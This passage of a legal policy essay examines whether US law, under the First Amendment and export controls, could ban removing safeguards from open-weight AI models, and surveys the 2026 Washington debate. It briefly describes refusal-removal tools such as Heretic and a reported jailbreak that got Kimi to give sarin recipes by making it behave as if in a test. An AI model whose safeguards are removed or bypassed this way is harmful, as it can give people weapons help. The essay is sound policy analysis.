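All of these cases concerned programs that people had written. It is disputed whether the same protection extends to weights, and no court appears to have decided the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida said at an early stage that she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output was speech, but she did not have to consider the weights.

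Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A developer could reply that researchers learn a great deal by examining weights, for example when they look for the pattern that accompanies refusals. But an object can be informative without being speech, as a rock is to a geologist.

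Others take the opposite view. An article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" themselves, which would bring strict scrutiny, though it concedes that the point is contestable. Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses on what models produce. It argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas regardless of their source, and that companies make expressive choices when they select training data and shape guardrails. The second argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show its users as expressive.

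If shaping a model's guardrails is expressive, removing them may be too. Perplexity would have a good claim to First Amendment protection, because it chose examples to make DeepSeek's model discuss subjects that China censors. Someone who runs a program that strips out every refusal would have a weaker claim, because they make far fewer choices about what the model says.

Salib (2024) argues that a model's answers do not express its developer's views, because systems like ChatGPT can produce almost anything, including opinions that neither the developer nor the user has held. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle even though everyone at OpenAI might disagree.

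That convincingly answers the argument about expressive choices, but it is less convincing against the argument about receiving ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the readers' rights, regardless of whether the foreign senders had any. It has never decided whether readers have the same rights when no human wrote the message. Even Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection when the government burdens speech indirectly, and the Lawfare article on safety laws acknowledges that a law regulating weights could be unconstitutional. A ban on safeguard removal would therefore face a plausible challenge even if weights were not speech.

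### Four possible bans

*Corley* is harder to apply to safeguard removal than it first appears. The studios objected to DeCSS because it decrypted DVDs. If the government stopped the hospital from removing refusals, its main concern would be what the model might then tell people. An interest in keeping information from people is hard to describe as unrelated to suppressing expression. The government would have a stronger case with a model that breaks into computers by itself, because there the harm comes from what the software does.

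A ban would also be hard to word. Congress could forbid removing any safeguard the developer had installed, which would avoid naming subjects, but the law would then protect DeepSeek's political refusals and burden far more speech than public safety requires. A list of forbidden subjects would be narrower, but it would define the offence by content. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) argues that regulating the contents of the documents that set out a model's values runs into the First Amendment. The list invites a similar objection, because the government would be choosing what models must not discuss.

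A ban on altering a private copy would restrict the least communication, because the hospital communicates nothing to anyone when it changes a file on its own server. If a judge saw the change as conduct rather than speech, the government would need only a rational reason for the ban. The hospital would argue that the ban prevents it from receiving lawful information about poisons. It could also cite *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, although it could punish people who sold them.

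The government's reasons for banning private alteration are also comparatively weak, because an altered model on a hospital server harms nobody unless somebody misuses it. The ban also wouldn't stop people from getting past refusals without changing the weights. CBS News reports that researchers at the security firm Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin by interfering with its instructions and making it respond as if it were in a test environment. A ban limited to people who alter a model to commit a crime would probably survive in court. A blanket ban might survive only if the court decided that neither the weights nor the answers were protected.

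Publishing an altered model is closer to what Corley did, because one upload can supply thousands of people. The argument that weights are speech is also weaker than it was for DeCSS, which programmers could read. The government's best statute would cover only models that tests had shown could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons. It would exclude the many altered models that lack especially dangerous knowledge. The government would still have to explain why the statute's real target was not the model's answers.

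Federal law already restricts some information about weapons. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends this. A ban on publishing altered models regardless of the publisher's intent would be much broader.

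A ban on publishing removal tools would resemble *Corley* most closely. A tool like Heretic has the strongest claim to be speech because programmers write and read its source code, but they also wrote and read the source code of DeCSS. The government would need to limit the ban to software designed mainly for removing safeguards, as section 1201 does for digital locks. Otherwise the ban would also cover general-purpose fine-tuning software.

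The ban could hardly cover a research paper that explains the method, given what the government accepted about Green's book. Subtracting the refusal pattern takes one line of mathematics, so a competent programmer could rebuild the tool from the paper. The government would say that most people could not do this, and that keeping a ready-made tool from them is worthwhile. *Corley* supports that argument, because a law can pass intermediate scrutiny without solving the whole problem.

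Requiring a licence for every release raises a different objection, because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they speak. The judges in *Bernstein* objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, a firm deadline or review by a court. The Constitution may require procedures like those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a film censorship board to decide quickly, go to court promptly to stop a film, and prove there that the law did not protect it.

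Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, October), accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible advice for a legislator, since a court could strike down a system that assumes weights are not speech if it disagreed.

But deadlines like those in *Freedman* could force a regulator to allow a release before it had finished testing the model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests borrowing from the staged processes American agencies use to certify aircraft and approve drugs, and drug approval can take years. If every altered model counted as a new release, the regulator would have thousands of applications to consider. Exempting small changes would reduce that number, but it would also exempt safeguard removal, which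 is among the smallest changes.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls are an existing licensing system that might apply to weights. They restrict the movement of goods, technology and information to foreign countries and people (Cremean, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under a 2018 statute, so it can act without a new law.

BIS tried to control weights in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* confirms that the rule did not cover open-weight models. The government later announced it would not enforce the rule, and a replacement that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls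 In The Cloud* (2026).

The export regulations also exclude most technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution. The hospital can therefore send an unmodified Apache-licensed model to a colleague in Canada without a licence from BIS. The exclusion doesn't cover the hospital's altered version, which isn't public, but the regulations no longer have an entry written for weights. The exclusion is less certain to cover a model whose licence limits redistribution, because its developer has arguably restricted further distribution.

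Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls work only at the right "chokepoints". Advanced chips are an obvious candidate. The November rule requires a licence to supply them to data centres that provide companies based in China with remote computing power equivalent to more than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could slow the training of a large new model, but someone can remove a model's refusals on a single server. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, similarly argues that the controls focus on creating models although capabilities spread mostly through fine-tuning and deployment.

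The government can also act before anyone publishes the weights. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all its customers.

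A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers if BIS now treats AI models themselves as controlled technology. BIS could send a similar letter to a company that was about to release weights, or to a modifier who had announced an upload. Either would have much the same complaint as Bernstein, that the government required permission to publish without clear standards or a deadline for its decision.

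Even the November rule may exceed BIS's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had previously told companies that selling computing power was not an export and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

One part of the regulations still applies after weights are public. It bars Americans from knowingly helping a foreign chemical or biological weapons programme, even with technology that is otherwise exempt. An engineer who altered a public model for such a programme could break the law, but one who altered the same model for a hospital would not. The rule depends on whom the engineer helps, similar to the British offence, which depends on the purpose of the change.

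Export controls don't cover imports, so they can't stop an American from downloading a Chinese model. The president's emergency powers over foreign trade do cover imports, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from them. In 2020, judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

### The dispute in Washington in 2026

The political argument began over Chinese models. On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes the suggested restrictions as retaliation for Chinese firms' alleged distillation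 of American models.

Companies that use open models objected quickly. In a July 22 letter, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that denying American startups access to models available abroad would be a "tax on intelligence". According to the Atlantic Council, they cited a survey in which nearly half the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia organised a separate letter, which more than 70 companies eventually signed. Its signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban. OpenAI and Google were not among the original signatories and joined days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence (Masnick 2026).

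Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. In his headline, Masnick acknowledges that Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open-weight models, but accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. He also notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so restrictions would hurt it less than its competitors. That is a fair reason to examine its proposals closely, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about safeguards. The thousands of altered models support his view that safeguards are easy to remove, but are weaker evidence on whether openness helps researchers design better ones.

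Other proposals fall between a ban and no restrictions. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but wants developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks. Just Security suggests making access to the American market depend on safety tests for every model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting leading companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they regularly release open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. All three proposals would mainly regulate developers, so a hospital that altered an approved model might have no new duties.

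Members of Congress have shown some interest in altered models. After the April demonstration to House members, Senator Maggie Hassan pressed Hugging Face to stop people from using its site to create sexual deepfakes of women and children, according to EIN Presswire's *Senator Hassan Presses AI Model Platform on Need to Combat Nonconsensual Deepfakes*. Her request did not propose a new offence.

Most of the better-known proposals concern developers or China. On August 3 five Democratic senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a statutory framework for evaluating the most advanced models. They complained that the administration's unpredictable restrictions were pushing customers towards Chinese open-weight models (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). In September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI"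 and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*). A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. That might have made it illegal to download DeepSeek's models, but not to alter an American one.

None of these bills would ban people from modifying a model they already have. A less prominent bill may do so, but no proposal to ban safeguard removal itself appears to have entered the national debate.
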